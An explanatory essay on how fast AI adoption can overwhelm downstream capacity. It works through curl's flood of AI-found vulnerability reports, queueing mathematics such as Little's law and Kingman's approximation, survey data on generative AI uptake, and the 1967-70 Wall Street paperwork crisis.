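# Risks when AI deployment succeeds faster than institutions can absorb it

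## What it means for AI uptake to outrun capacity

AI systems can cause harm while working as intended, when people adopt them faster than the surrounding organizations, infrastructure and overseers can expand. A small example is curl, a free program for moving data across the internet that has billions of installations. In 2026, security researchers using AI sent its maintainers a flood of reports about flaws in the code, most of them accurate. By October the maintainers felt "strained, overloaded" (Daniel Stenberg, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026), and they decided to handle minor flaws in public, which gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them.

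The risk is that fast, successful adoption causes harm even when nobody misuses the technology and the model doesn't malfunction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment written for governments, sorts AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and this one is systemic. Each user may have a good reason to use the system, and each answer may be correct, but the combined load exceeds what somebody further along the process can handle.

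Cases at Google and curl show the boundary between overload caused by bad AI output and overload caused by good output. According to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, Google stopped accepting one class of reports to the program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. A better model would have spared them much of that work. At curl, better models increased the load. The project ended its own bounty in February 2026 because of made-up reports. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that such reports have practically disappeared since the spring, and that the ones arriving now are "typically accurate and correct". These take longer to deal with, because a maintainer can dismiss nonsense quickly but has to think about a plausible claim.

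In practice the line is less clear than these two cases suggest. On November 5 a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 alleged vulnerabilities in a single email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that five were real vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one proposed a fix that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified real problems, but 40 were wrongly labelled as vulnerabilities. One could fairly call the labelling a malfunction. An earlier batch was less accurate. A critical review of Anthropic's flaw-finding programme by the security firm VulnCheck reports that, of five findings about curl, one was a vulnerability, one was a bug and three were false alarms. Better labels would have let the maintainers put off some of the November work, but the 41 problems would still have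 needed fixing, and eleven of them were still open on November 18.

### The vocabulary, in a clinic

Suppose 90 people a week ask a clinic for an appointment, and its doctors can see at most 100. The *arrival rate*, the amount of new work arriving per unit of time, is 90 a week. *Capacity*, the most work the system can complete in that time, is 100 a week. *Utilization* is the arrival rate divided by capacity, here 90 percent. The *backlog* is the work that has arrived but is not yet finished, here everyone who has asked for an appointment and not yet had it. *Lead time* is the delay between deciding to add capacity and having it. The clinic might need 26 weeks to advertise a post, interview, and wait for the new doctor to work out a notice period. The ten unused slots each week are a *buffer*, spare capacity that absorbs a surge. Spare stock or time can serve the same purpose.

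Now a new booking app works as intended and makes it easier to ask for an appointment, and requests rise to 120 a week. The buffer absorbs ten of the thirty extra requests, and the backlog grows by the other twenty every week until the new doctor starts half a year later, when 520 people are waiting. The new doctor brings capacity to 130 a week, which leaves only ten slots a week for working off the backlog. The clinic needs another 52 weeks to clear it, so the backlog lasts a year and a half in total.

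### Little's law

One simple relation connects these quantities. Little's law holds that the average number of items in a system equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average time an item spends there:

L = λ × W

Here L is the average number of people in the system, λ the arrival rate and W the average time each person spends there. If the clinic in its quiet period has 45 people on its books on an average day, and 90 arrive each week, the average person waits 45 / 90 = half a week. The clinic can calculate this without timing any patients.

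*Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) derives the result from a graph of the number of items present over a long period T. Dividing the area under the curve, A, by T gives the average number present, L. Each item accumulates waiting time while it is present, so A is also the total waiting time, and dividing it by the number of arrivals, N, gives the average wait, W. Since the arrival rate λ is N / T, L = λ × W. This holds regardless of the number of servers or the order in which they serve items.

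The law in this form assumes a steady state, meaning that the arrival rate and the pace of service do not drift. A growing backlog breaks that assumption. Little and Graves show, however, that the relation is still exact over any period that begins and ends with the system empty, however uneven the traffic. The clinic's 78-week backlog meets that condition if we ignore the few people already on the books. The backlog climbs to 520 and falls back to zero in straight lines, so it averages 260. With 120 arrivals a week, the average wait is 260 / 120, or about 2.2 weeks. Someone who asks at the worst moment waits four weeks.

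Sizing a system to its average load can leave it short of capacity. Little and Graves take a maternity ward with five births a day and an average stay of 2.5 days, which gives an average of 12.5 mothers in the ward. A ward with 13 beds would often run out because births bunch together. Little's law alone is not enough to determine how much spare room the ward needs, and the amount matters because waits lengthen steeply as utilization nears 100 percent.

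Curl's figures allow a rough calculation of the same kind. In September 2025, the project received three or four security reports a week, and its team of seven needed anything from hours to several days to assess each one, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). If a typical assessment took two days, about one report was under assessment at any moment. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* letter of October 24, 2026 describes a spell that month when about ten new reports came in per day. If each still took two days, twenty would be open at once, for what had been a team of seven a year earlier. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the team could keep up, and a team that falls behind takes longer over each report. The slides for a talk that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), describe the reports as "easy to generate" and "hard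 to process".

### Why speed matters apart from the final amount

When new capacity takes a long time to build, a technology's burden depends on how its use grows over time as well as on its eventual effects, such as how many jobs it changes or how much power it draws. Suppose demand for a service in one region will grow by 60 units in all, the region has a buffer of 20 units, and new capacity takes five years to build.

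If demand grows by 60 units over fifteen years, it rises by 4 units a year. The 20-unit buffer lasts five years, and by then the capacity that planners ordered at the start is arriving, so there is no shortage. If the same growth takes four years, demand rises by 15 units a year, uses up the buffer in sixteen months, and is 40 units above capacity by the end of the fourth year. Even if planners ordered all 60 units on the first day, none would arrive until year five. As a rule of thumb, a system copes if yearly growth multiplied by lead time is no larger than the buffer. The slower growth just meets this test (4 × 5 = 20), while the faster growth far exceeds the buffer (15 × 5 = 75).

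The rule assumes that planners order capacity only when demand starts to rise. With a good forecast they could order years earlier, and fast growth would do no damage. Fast growth is therefore harmful largely to the extent that it is unexpected, or that nobody is willing to pay for capacity before the need is certain. That reluctance is often sensible, because capacity built for demand that never comes is wasted.

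*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) applies this point to jobs. Its economic model fixes the share of work that AI eventually automates and varies only how quickly firms reach that share. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve with a speed parameter κ. The total number of displaced workers does not depend on κ, but the peak yearly flow does, and equals the automated share times κ, divided by four. The paper compares a transition that takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of final adoption with one that takes 4.4 years. Displacement peaks at 2.625 percent of the workforce a year on the slow path and, by the same formula, at about 8.7 percent on the fast path.

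Displaced workers then pass through retraining, which has a ceiling. The number who complete it each year is

M = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

where U is the number of people in the queue, Z is the capacity of the retraining system, and ρ is the rate at which a person would finish if there were no crowding. When U is small, M is close to ρU and everyone moves at their natural pace. When U is large, M flattens out at Z, and each additional person mostly slows down the others. Workers who face a long queue, and lower wages at the end of it because many others are arriving in the same jobs, may stop trying and leave the labor force for good. With capacity set at the slow path's peak flow, 8 percent of displaced workers do so on the slow path and 26 percent on the fast one.

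The 8 percent is a benchmark from data on displaced workers, while the 26 percent comes from simulating a kind of transition that nobody has observed. Faster adoption also brings productivity gains forward, and in the model these offset the harm if they reach 7.2 percent in terms of welfare, or 12 percent in terms of market output. The welfare threshold rises as capacity gets scarcer, but it falls again at the lowest capacity Levy Yeyati considers, because so many workers give up even on the slow path that faster adoption adds less harm. Speed therefore does the most damage where a system could have coped with a slower transition.

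### Where the idea comes from

Lawyers have long discussed a version of this as the *pacing problem*, in which technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that legal mechanisms are, if anything, slowing down, and that the gap leaves some problems under rules that no longer fit them and others without meaningful oversight. The American ban on food additives that cause cancer in animals shows how long an outdated rule can last. Congress passed it in 1958, when people thought carcinogens were rare. Scientists soon found that perhaps half of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at high enough doses, but Congress did not update the law until 1996.

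Acting sooner is also difficult. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes lawmakers as caught between "reckless action" on too few facts and "paralysis". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, which dates from 1980. Early on, intervention is possible but nobody knows the effects, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. Laws also take a very long time to make, so work on them has to start early, when it is hard to know what they should require.

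In management research, *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. The paper's central claim is that this ability depends on what the firm already knows. Cohen and Levinthal cite an experiment in which students who had first learned the programming language Pascal picked up LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Because learning builds on earlier learning, a firm that skips an early round of investment may be shut out of later ones. If they are right, money alone cannot much shorten the time a firm needs to build this capacity.

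Two papers apply the idea to AI. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) argues that since the best models are now available to almost everyone, differences in results must come from absorptive capacity. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that firms that had already invested in digital infrastructure and skills were more likely to adopt generative AI where their work was exposed to it, though it measures adoption only indirectly, through job advertisements.

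A firm that cannot absorb AI will not adopt much of it, but this limits the strain only where the adopter also bears the extra work. The researchers who run AI tools on curl absorb the technology easily, and the resulting work falls to volunteers who had no part in the decision.

*Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023) divides nine risks among unreliability, misuse and systemic risk, and lists "Disruptions from Outpaced Societal Adaptation" as one of the systemic risks. This category covers the effects of overly rapid adoption at scale on the labor market, schools, public discourse and mental health. One example is the schools and universities that banned ChatGPT soon after its release because they could not tell students' work from the machine's. The paper identifies where disruption might appear, but not how fast is too fast. Determining that requires an arrival rate, a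 capacity and a lead time for each system.

### Computing, electricity and oversight

Fast adoption could test the limits of retraining programs, courts and schools, but nearly every use of AI draws on the same three capacities: computing, electricity and oversight. Computing capacity consists of the chips and data centers used to train models and to run trained models to answer requests, which is called *inference*. Electricity capacity includes power plants and the lines and transformers that deliver their power. *Oversight capacity* is the amount of AI activity that people, such as curl's maintainers, and their tools can examine well enough to catch and correct errors.

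Expanding one kind of capacity can strain others. A new data center eases a shortage of computing, but it also draws more power from the grid and produces more work that people have to check.

The three also differ in how quickly people notice a shortage. When computing runs short, requests slow down or fail, and users notice within minutes. Grid operators have to match supply and demand from moment to moment, so they notice even sooner when load is too high or drops suddenly, as it did in the data center disconnection of July 2026. A shortage of oversight need not slow the AI's output, because a reviewer who has fallen behind can skim it or approve it without reading. Any errors are then found later, if at all.

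## How fast AI use is growing, and the case that it will spread slowly

The S-shaped curve in Levy Yeyati's model of AI adoption describes how new technologies tend to spread: a few people start, others copy them, and growth tails off as fewer people remain to join. Its formula is the logistic equation:

da/dt = κa(1 − a)

Here a is the share of eventual users who have already adopted, da/dt is the rate at which that share grows, and κ sets the speed. Growth depends on both existing users and people who have yet to join, so it is slow when either group is small. The product a(1 − a) is largest at a = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so adoption grows fastest at that point, at a rate of κ/4 a year.

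The equation also gives the time adoption takes to rise from 10 to 90 percent. The ratio of adopters to non-adopters, a/(1 − a), grows exponentially at rate κ. It is 1/9 at 10 percent adoption and 9 at 90 percent, an 81-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so the rise takes 4.39/κ years.

Levy Yeyati's slow path of 14.6 years therefore corresponds to κ = 0.3, and at its peak 7.5 percent of eventual users join per year. The fast path of 4.4 years corresponds to κ = 1, with a peak of 25 percent per year. Levy Yeyati stresses that κ depends on many firms' choices about when and how deeply to adopt, and is not fixed by the technology, so it can change partway up the curve.

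### How many people use it

The most detailed ongoing measurement of AI use in the United States is the Real-Time Population Survey, which surveys about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 online each quarter. Its designers copied the wording of the government's main labor survey so that they could check and weight their sample against it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs and 62 percent of adults used it for any purpose. In August 2024, the figures were 33 and 45 percent, according to a summary with the same title that the team wrote for the research group Equitable Growth (2026).

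An online panel might attract people who are comfortable with technology, so Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, compared theirs with a Pew survey that sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found that 27 percent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024, and the figure from the online panel was 29 percent some months later.

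The same paper compares AI with the personal computer. In 1984, three years after IBM released its PC, 25 percent of workers used a computer on the job. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, 27 percent used generative AI at work. The gap was much wider outside work, 34 percent for AI and 5 percent for the PC, probably because a PC was expensive and ChatGPT is free. The starting dates are debatable. Three popular computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make PC adoption look slower. The 2026 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in *Management Science*, has higher estimates for late 2024 and concludes that AI spread faster than the PC at work too.

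Two points on a logistic curve are enough to estimate κ if we assume that everyone will eventually adopt. The PC and internet figures below are approximate and come from Bick, Blandin and Deming.

| Technology | Share of people using it | Implied κ | Implied time from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer, any use | 20% (1984) to 70% (2003) | 0.12 | 37 years |
| Internet, any use | 20% (1997) to 60% (2002) | 0.36 | 12 years |
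| Generative AI, any use | 45% (Aug 2024) to 62% (May 2026) | 0.39 | 11 years |
| Generative AI, at work | 33% (Aug 2024) to 45% (May 2026) | 0.29 | 15 years |

By this rough measure, AI's lead over the internet comes mostly from its first two years, and the two have since spread at about the same pace. AI use at work is close to the slow path of κ = 0.3, but this estimate is sensitive to the assumed share of workers who will ever use AI on the job. If that share is only 60 percent, the same two figures imply κ = 0.51 and a transition of under nine years.

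Other surveys differ on how many workers use AI. The Federal Reserve's household survey found that one in four workers used generative AI on the job in October 2025 (The Washington Times, 2026). Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, gives about 41 percent for November, based on the Real-Time Population Survey. A Gallup poll from early 2026 found that half of employees used AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. Surveys also differ on whether use is growing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, lists one recent survey in which use at work fell.

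Firms report much lower AI use than workers do. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and 20 to 23 percent expected to use it within six months. Most firms are small, and large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, finds that the 18 percent of firms using AI around the turn of the year employed 32 percent of workers.

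Earlier Census figures are not comparable with current ones. Until November 2025 the question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services", but it now covers any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The wording matters a great deal, since *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that five times as many European firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production.

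### How much they use it

A person who asks a chatbot one question a week and a programmer who works with AI all day both count as users. To measure intensity, Bick and colleagues ask workers how many days they used AI in the past week and how long they actively used it on those days. The answers come in broad bands, such as one to four hours, so the resulting estimate is a range. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025) estimate in their November slides, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI + Generative AI in the Labor Market*, that workers actively use AI for 2.0 to 8.1 percent of all work hours.

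The midpoint of that range rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. Over roughly the same period, the share of workers who had used AI in the past week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 percent. Users grew by 39 percent and assisted hours by 54 percent, so roughly three quarters of the growth in hours came from new users. Use per person rose only a little, which fits the finding of Bick and colleagues that weekly hours per work user have stayed flat.

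They call current adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but only about 3 percent of detailed work tasks have a majority of workers using it, and no task has more than 70 percent. The Stanford lab's figures show a similar pattern, with nearly 90 percent of users turning to AI every week but only a quarter every day.

### AI as normal technology

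The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025 with the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which were transformative but took decades to have their full effect. They distinguish progress in AI methods, such as a better language model, from the building of useful products and from adoption, in which people and firms change how they work. Different things limit the speed of each stage, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

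One of these limits is safety. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier catalogued about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods are harder to test for every situation in which people will use them. The company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the model relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

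Organizations also change slowly, even where errors do little harm. Much of a firm's knowledge is unwritten, and workers have to learn new habits. Electric power raised factory productivity only after owners redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained people. This took nearly 40 years from the opening of Edison's first central generating station. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that headline adoption figures overstate use. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but most of them used it rarely, and it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

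The 2026 figures support a good deal of this. AI use is 10.4 percent among practical nurses and 78.8 percent among software developers. Among medical secretaries, whose work is mostly paperwork, it is 16.8 percent, where a common measure of exposure to AI predicted 61 percent. Equitable Growth attributes gaps of this kind to privacy rules and the consequences of errors. Management also matters. *Mind the Gap* reports that 43 percent of American workers used AI on the job in early 2026, against 32 percent of Europeans, and that differences in worker and firm characteristics and in how actively employers encourage AI use account statistically for nearly all of the gap. Senior executives in seven countries told researchers in mid-2026 that they expected only modest growth over three years, with a net 4 percent of firms moving from no AI to some.

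Other evidence points to a faster pace than the essay suggests. AI-assisted work hours are growing at a rate equivalent to κ of about 0.3. If that continued and every hour of work were eventually open to AI, half of all hours would be AI-assisted in about nine years, which is slower than the most dramatic forecasts but much faster than electrification. Bick and colleagues also find that American industries with 10 percentage points more AI use had 2.9 points more productivity growth between 2022 and 2025, though they warn that this is a correlation over a short period. Still, factory electrification took decades to show up in productivity statistics.

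In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the labor market but argued that AI's dangers were abnormal. They replied in May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, by restating their argument and limiting its scope. Their claim about slow economic change depends on how fast AI diffuses, while their claim about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Well-meaning users, such as the researchers who report flaws to curl, do not need to go through it either, so slow diffusion across the economy would not have spared curl's maintainers.

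In a second post that month, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues discussed Google's announcement that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They criticized Google for describing thousands of lines of instructions as a single prompt, and for releasing neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the project as part of the growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no help.

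### How a surge can follow a slow start

Slow early adoption is weak evidence that adoption will stay slow. In Bick and colleagues' model, a worker uses AI for a task if the gain outweighs the effort that worker needs to adopt it, which includes learning to use it, checking the rules and changing routines. If many workers would need similar effort, a small increase in the gain can lead many of them to adopt AI at once.

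In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, the yearly cost of fitting an AI tool into a firm's work follows a bell curve, with an average of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $10,000. The tool is worth $20,000 a year to each firm at first, and its value rises by $10,000 every year. If each firm adopts the tool once its value covers the cost, one firm adopts at the start, 23 have adopted after one year, 159 after two, 500 after three and 841 after four. The tool improves at a steady pace, but more than two thirds of the firms adopt it in the third and fourth years.

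A better product can produce a sharper jump. Suppose that after one year, when 23 firms have adopted the tool, a company sells a version that works with existing software and halves every firm's cost. The tool is still worth $30,000, but 841 firms would now gain from it. The model is no more capable than before, but demand had been building up while the tool was too awkward to use. An agent that completes a whole job instead of helping with parts of it could have the same effect by increasing what firms gain. The real surge would be less abrupt, since firms would not all notice the product on the same day.

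Levy Yeyati draws a parallel with Henry Ford, who reorganized his Highland Park plant around the moving assembly line in 1913 and 1914. Output per worker tripled within eighteen months, but annual staff turnover reached 370 percent before Ford more than doubled wages to keep people. AI use by European firms, a milder example, was roughly flat from 2021 to 2023 and has more than doubled since.

In the American data, software and management come closest to a surge. AI assisted 9.2 percent of computer and mathematical workers' hours in late 2024, 9.7 percent a year later, and 15.1 percent two quarters after that, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. The share of managers using AI at work rose from 49.6 to 71.9 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. That implies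 a κ of nearly 1, but more than half of the rise came in a single quarter, and without that quarter κ is about 0.6.

The figure for personal care workers rose from 14.6 to 20.8 percent over the same year. In one quarter in between it was 37.3 percent, which is almost certainly noise, and the software and management figures also come from small parts of the sample. When some readers warmed to the AI as Normal Technology thesis after a disappointing GPT-5, Kapoor and Narayanan told them that one product release is weak evidence about it. Two strong quarters in software call for the same caution.

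The measure of hours may also miss what is changing fastest in software, because it counts only the time a person spends actively using AI. If a programmer takes ten minutes to instruct an agent that then runs for eight hours, the survey records ten minutes, even though the agent uses inference computing the whole time and produces eight hours' worth of code that somebody has to review.

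## Why delays rise steeply as a system nears full load

How long that code waits for a reviewer depends mostly on how busy the reviewers already are. A team that is busy 80 percent of the time can take on a few more tasks with little extra delay, but at 95 percent, the same few tasks can double the wait.

Delays rise steeply near full load because work arrives unevenly and there is little spare time to catch up. Suppose a clerk needs exactly half an hour for each case, and a new case arrives every 31 minutes. The clerk is busy 97 percent of the time, yet no case ever waits. If the same number of cases arrive at random moments, several sometimes come close together, and at other times the clerk has nothing to do. The clerk can't use that idle time to work on cases that haven't arrived yet. With an average of one spare minute in every 31, a clerk who falls an hour behind needs 31 hours to catch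 up, and more bunches will probably arrive before then. If a case arrived every 45 minutes on average, the same clerk would catch up in three hours.

### Kingman's approximation

In the simplest case, Little's law is enough to work out how long the wait will be. Let τ be the average time needed to handle a case (the service time), λ the arrival rate, ρ the utilization, and Wq the average wait before work on a case begins. A case that arrives at a random moment finds on average L cases ahead of it, including the one in progress. If each needs τ, then Wq = Lτ. Every case spends both its wait and its service time in the system, so by Little's law L = λ(Wq + τ). Since λτ is the utilization ρ, combining the two equations gives

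Wq = ρ(Wq + τ), and therefore Wq = [ρ/(1 − ρ)] × τ

The wait appears on both sides of the first equation because a longer wait means more cases are in line when the next one arrives. The closer ρ is to 1, the more of each delay passes on to later cases.

This derivation assumes that service times follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases are short, a few are very long, and the time already spent on a case is no guide to the time remaining. In 1961 the mathematician John Kingman published an approximation that drops this assumption:

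Wq ≈ [ρ/(1 − ρ)] × [(ca² + cs²)/2] × τ

The term ρ/(1 − ρ) measures congestion. The middle term measures variability. Here ca is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by the average gap, and cs is the same ratio for service times. Both equal 1 in the simplest case, so the middle term is 1 and drops out. If arrivals and service times are perfectly regular, both are zero and nobody waits. As *Diffusion approximation for stationary analysis of queues and their networks* (2014) explains, Kingman needed only the averages and spread of the gaps and service times, not their full distributions. The result is most accurate close to full load.

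The table gives the average wait as a multiple of the service time. In the last column, arrivals come in bursts, with ca² = 4.

| Utilization | Simplest case | Random arrivals, identical tasks | Bursty arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| 95% | 19 | 9.5 | 47.5 |
| 99% | 99 | 49.5 | 247.5 |

When load rises from 90 to 99 percent of capacity, the system handles a tenth more work, but tasks wait eleven times as long. Making the tasks more uniform shortens the wait at every load, but the wait still grows by the same factor.

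Sharing one line among several workers also helps. With ten clerks at 90 percent utilization, a case waits only about two thirds of a service time, because all ten are unlikely to be stuck on long cases at once. At 99 percent, the wait is nearly ten service times, about fourteen times as long. *Simple and explicit bounds for multi-server queues with 1/(1 − ρ) scaling* (2017) proves an upper bound on waits in systems with many servers. As utilization nears 100 percent, this bound grows in the same way.

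Variability in task times can affect waits more than average speed does. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies an exact version of the formula, valid for random arrivals, to teams that work with AI. Suppose people take exactly 40 minutes to complete a task by hand. With AI, they spend 10 minutes checking a draft, but one draft in ten contains an error that they miss and that later takes four hours to fix. The average time per task falls to 34 minutes. But if a task arrives every hour on average, the average wait rises from 40 minutes to about two hours, because each four-hour repair delays the tasks behind it.

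When tasks arrive every 41 minutes, the result reverses. When the team works by hand, it is busy 98 percent of the time and tasks wait more than 13 hours. With AI, it is busy 83 percent of the time and tasks wait about seven and a half hours. The tool can therefore reduce delays for a team near overload but increase them for a team with time to spare.

### When demand outgrows capacity

Kingman's approximation, like the basic form of Little's law, assumes a steady state, which a queue can take a long time to reach. At 99 percent utilization, a queue that starts empty needs more than ten thousand service times to come near the predicted average wait, so a short spell at that level does less harm than the table suggests.

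At 100 percent load and above, there is no steady state, and the formula no longer applies because its denominator, 1 − ρ, is zero or negative. The backlog grows for as long as the overload lasts, and random bunching hardly affects it. Adding up each day's arrivals minus completed cases, as in the clinic example, is then enough to estimate the backlog.

Take an office that receives 60 cases a day, a number that doubles every six months. It can clear 100 a day, and its capacity grows by 20 percent a year. After t years, arrivals are 60 × 4^t a day and capacity is 100 × 1.2^t. The two are equal when (4/1.2)^t = 100/60, which gives t = 0.42, or about five months. With 250 working days a year, the backlog B after one year is

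B = 250 × ∫ (60 × 4^t − 100 × 1.2^t) dt, from t = 0.42 to t = 1

which comes to about 7,400 cases.

| Month | New cases a day | Capacity a day | Backlog | Working days needed to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95 | 106 | almost none | under 1 |
| 6 | 120 | 110 | 100 | 1 |
| 9 | 170 | 115 | 2,100 | 18 |
| 12 | 240 | 120 | 7,400 | 62 |
| 15 | 339 | 126 | 17,700 | 141 |

The last column assumes that no new cases arrive in the meantime.

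In the fourth month the office is 90 percent busy, and Kingman's approximation gives a wait of about nine service times. The office clears 106 cases in an eight-hour day, or one every four and a half minutes, so the wait is only about forty minutes. That would not look like an emergency, but eight months later the office is 62 working days behind. Delay is a poor warning sign in a large, fast-growing system, and the managers would learn more by comparing the growth rates of demand and capacity.

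Even if demand stopped growing at the end of the first year, capacity would need almost four more years to reach 240 cases a day, and by then the backlog would be about 71,000 cases.

### Late hiring and impatient customers

Hiring, the obvious remedy, lowers the office's capacity before raising it. Suppose the office has 24 clerks at the end of the year, each clearing five cases a day, and the managers decide to add twelve. Recruiting takes three months. Training takes another three and occupies half of an experienced clerk's time for each trainee, so the office clears 30 fewer cases a day, or about 1,900 fewer in all. The new clerks then clear 60 cases a day and need six weeks to make up that loss. More than seven months after the decision, the office has cleared only as many cases as it would have without hiring, and it still can't keep up with the new ones.

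Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, made this point about programmers in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because new programmers take time to become useful and the people who teach them get less done. Brooks called the law an "outrageous oversimplification". Cases divide easily among clerks, so the office eventually gains from hiring, but a software project near its deadline may end before the new programmers have made up for the time spent teaching them.

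Some people in the queue give up, as displaced workers do in Levy Yeyati's model of retraining. This keeps the queue from growing without limit, so a backlog may be stable only because people are leaving without being served. Others apply again because they have heard nothing, and clerks have to recognize and close the duplicates. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, describes methods from 1999 for approximating queues in which demand changes over time and people give up or try again.

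Clerks under pressure also skip checks. This clears cases faster at first, but some come back. If a share p of finished cases returns for correction, the total flow of work is λ/(1 − p), so an office that is 90 percent busy reaches full load when one finished case in ten comes back. In the model of Bartolucci and Vivo, cutting checks can still be rational, because time spent on one draft delays all the others. As the queue grows, the reviewers let more AI drafts through unchecked and spend less time on the rest.

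### The Wall Street paperwork crisis

The American securities industry went through nearly all of this between 1967 and 1970. In 1965 investors traded five million shares a day on the New York Stock Exchange, and a study for the Exchange forecast about ten million a day by 1975. Trading reached that level in 1967 and passed twelve million in 1968 (Wells 2000, *Certificates and Computers*).

The trading floor coped well, but the brokers' back offices, which processed the trades, did not. Shares changed hands on paper certificates. The seller's broker had to find, check and deliver them, and a bank then replaced them with new ones in the buyer's name. A single trade could take 68 steps. Certificates for more than 100 shares were rare, so an investor who bought 500 shares usually received five certificates. If the certificates missed the deadline (four business days at first, later five), the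 trade counted as a "fail". The Exchange's members had $850 million in fails at the end of 1966, according to the *Study of Unsafe and Unsound Practices of Brokers and Dealers* (1971), a report to Congress by the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Two years later the total was $4.13 billion.

Brokers had an understandable reason for keeping so little spare capacity. Between the 1880s and the 1960s, trading volume had never risen three years in a row. A firm could lay off clerks in a slump, but it would still be left with a computer that had cost up to $1 million. Yet the same firms increased their sales staff from 38,500 to 52,500 in 1967 and 1968. According to the SEC (1971), the industry's own regulatory bodies first assumed that clerks could clear the backlog with a little extra effort.

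In May 1968 the Exchange estimated that its members had 28,000 clerical workers, 6,000 more than eighteen months earlier, and needed 9,000 more. Utilization was therefore about 130 percent. If that had continued without overtime or more hiring, roughly a quarter of each day's work would have gone undone, and by December the industry would have been about 35 working days behind. Year-end fails were worth only about six days of trading on the Exchange. The comparison is rough, since fails include only late deliveries, but firms had clearly found ways to close much of the gap.

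Brokerage firms had clerks work ten- and twelve-hour days and ran night shifts. They also put off everything except current trades, as Wells describes, so much of the backlog consisted of errors that nobody had traced and that did not count as fails. In 1969, firms returned to their records and discovered debts they had not known about. Errors and bad debts cost the Exchange's members $13 million in 1965 and $107 million in 1969.

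The new clerks added to these errors. Staff turnover reached 50 percent a year, and one executive complained that recruits did not know "simple arithmetic". According to the SEC, by the time firms had traced one day's errors, they had more to deal with. In May 1968 Lehman Brothers found that it could not identify the owners of $473 million of the securities it held, and that another $219 million in securities it owed to clients was missing. It resolved all but $7 million of this by the end of the year. Well-run firms suffered too, because a broker could not pass on a certificate it had not received. Kingman's approximation and the simple backlog calculation both take the arrival rate as given, so neither includes the extra work that the overload itself created on Wall Street.

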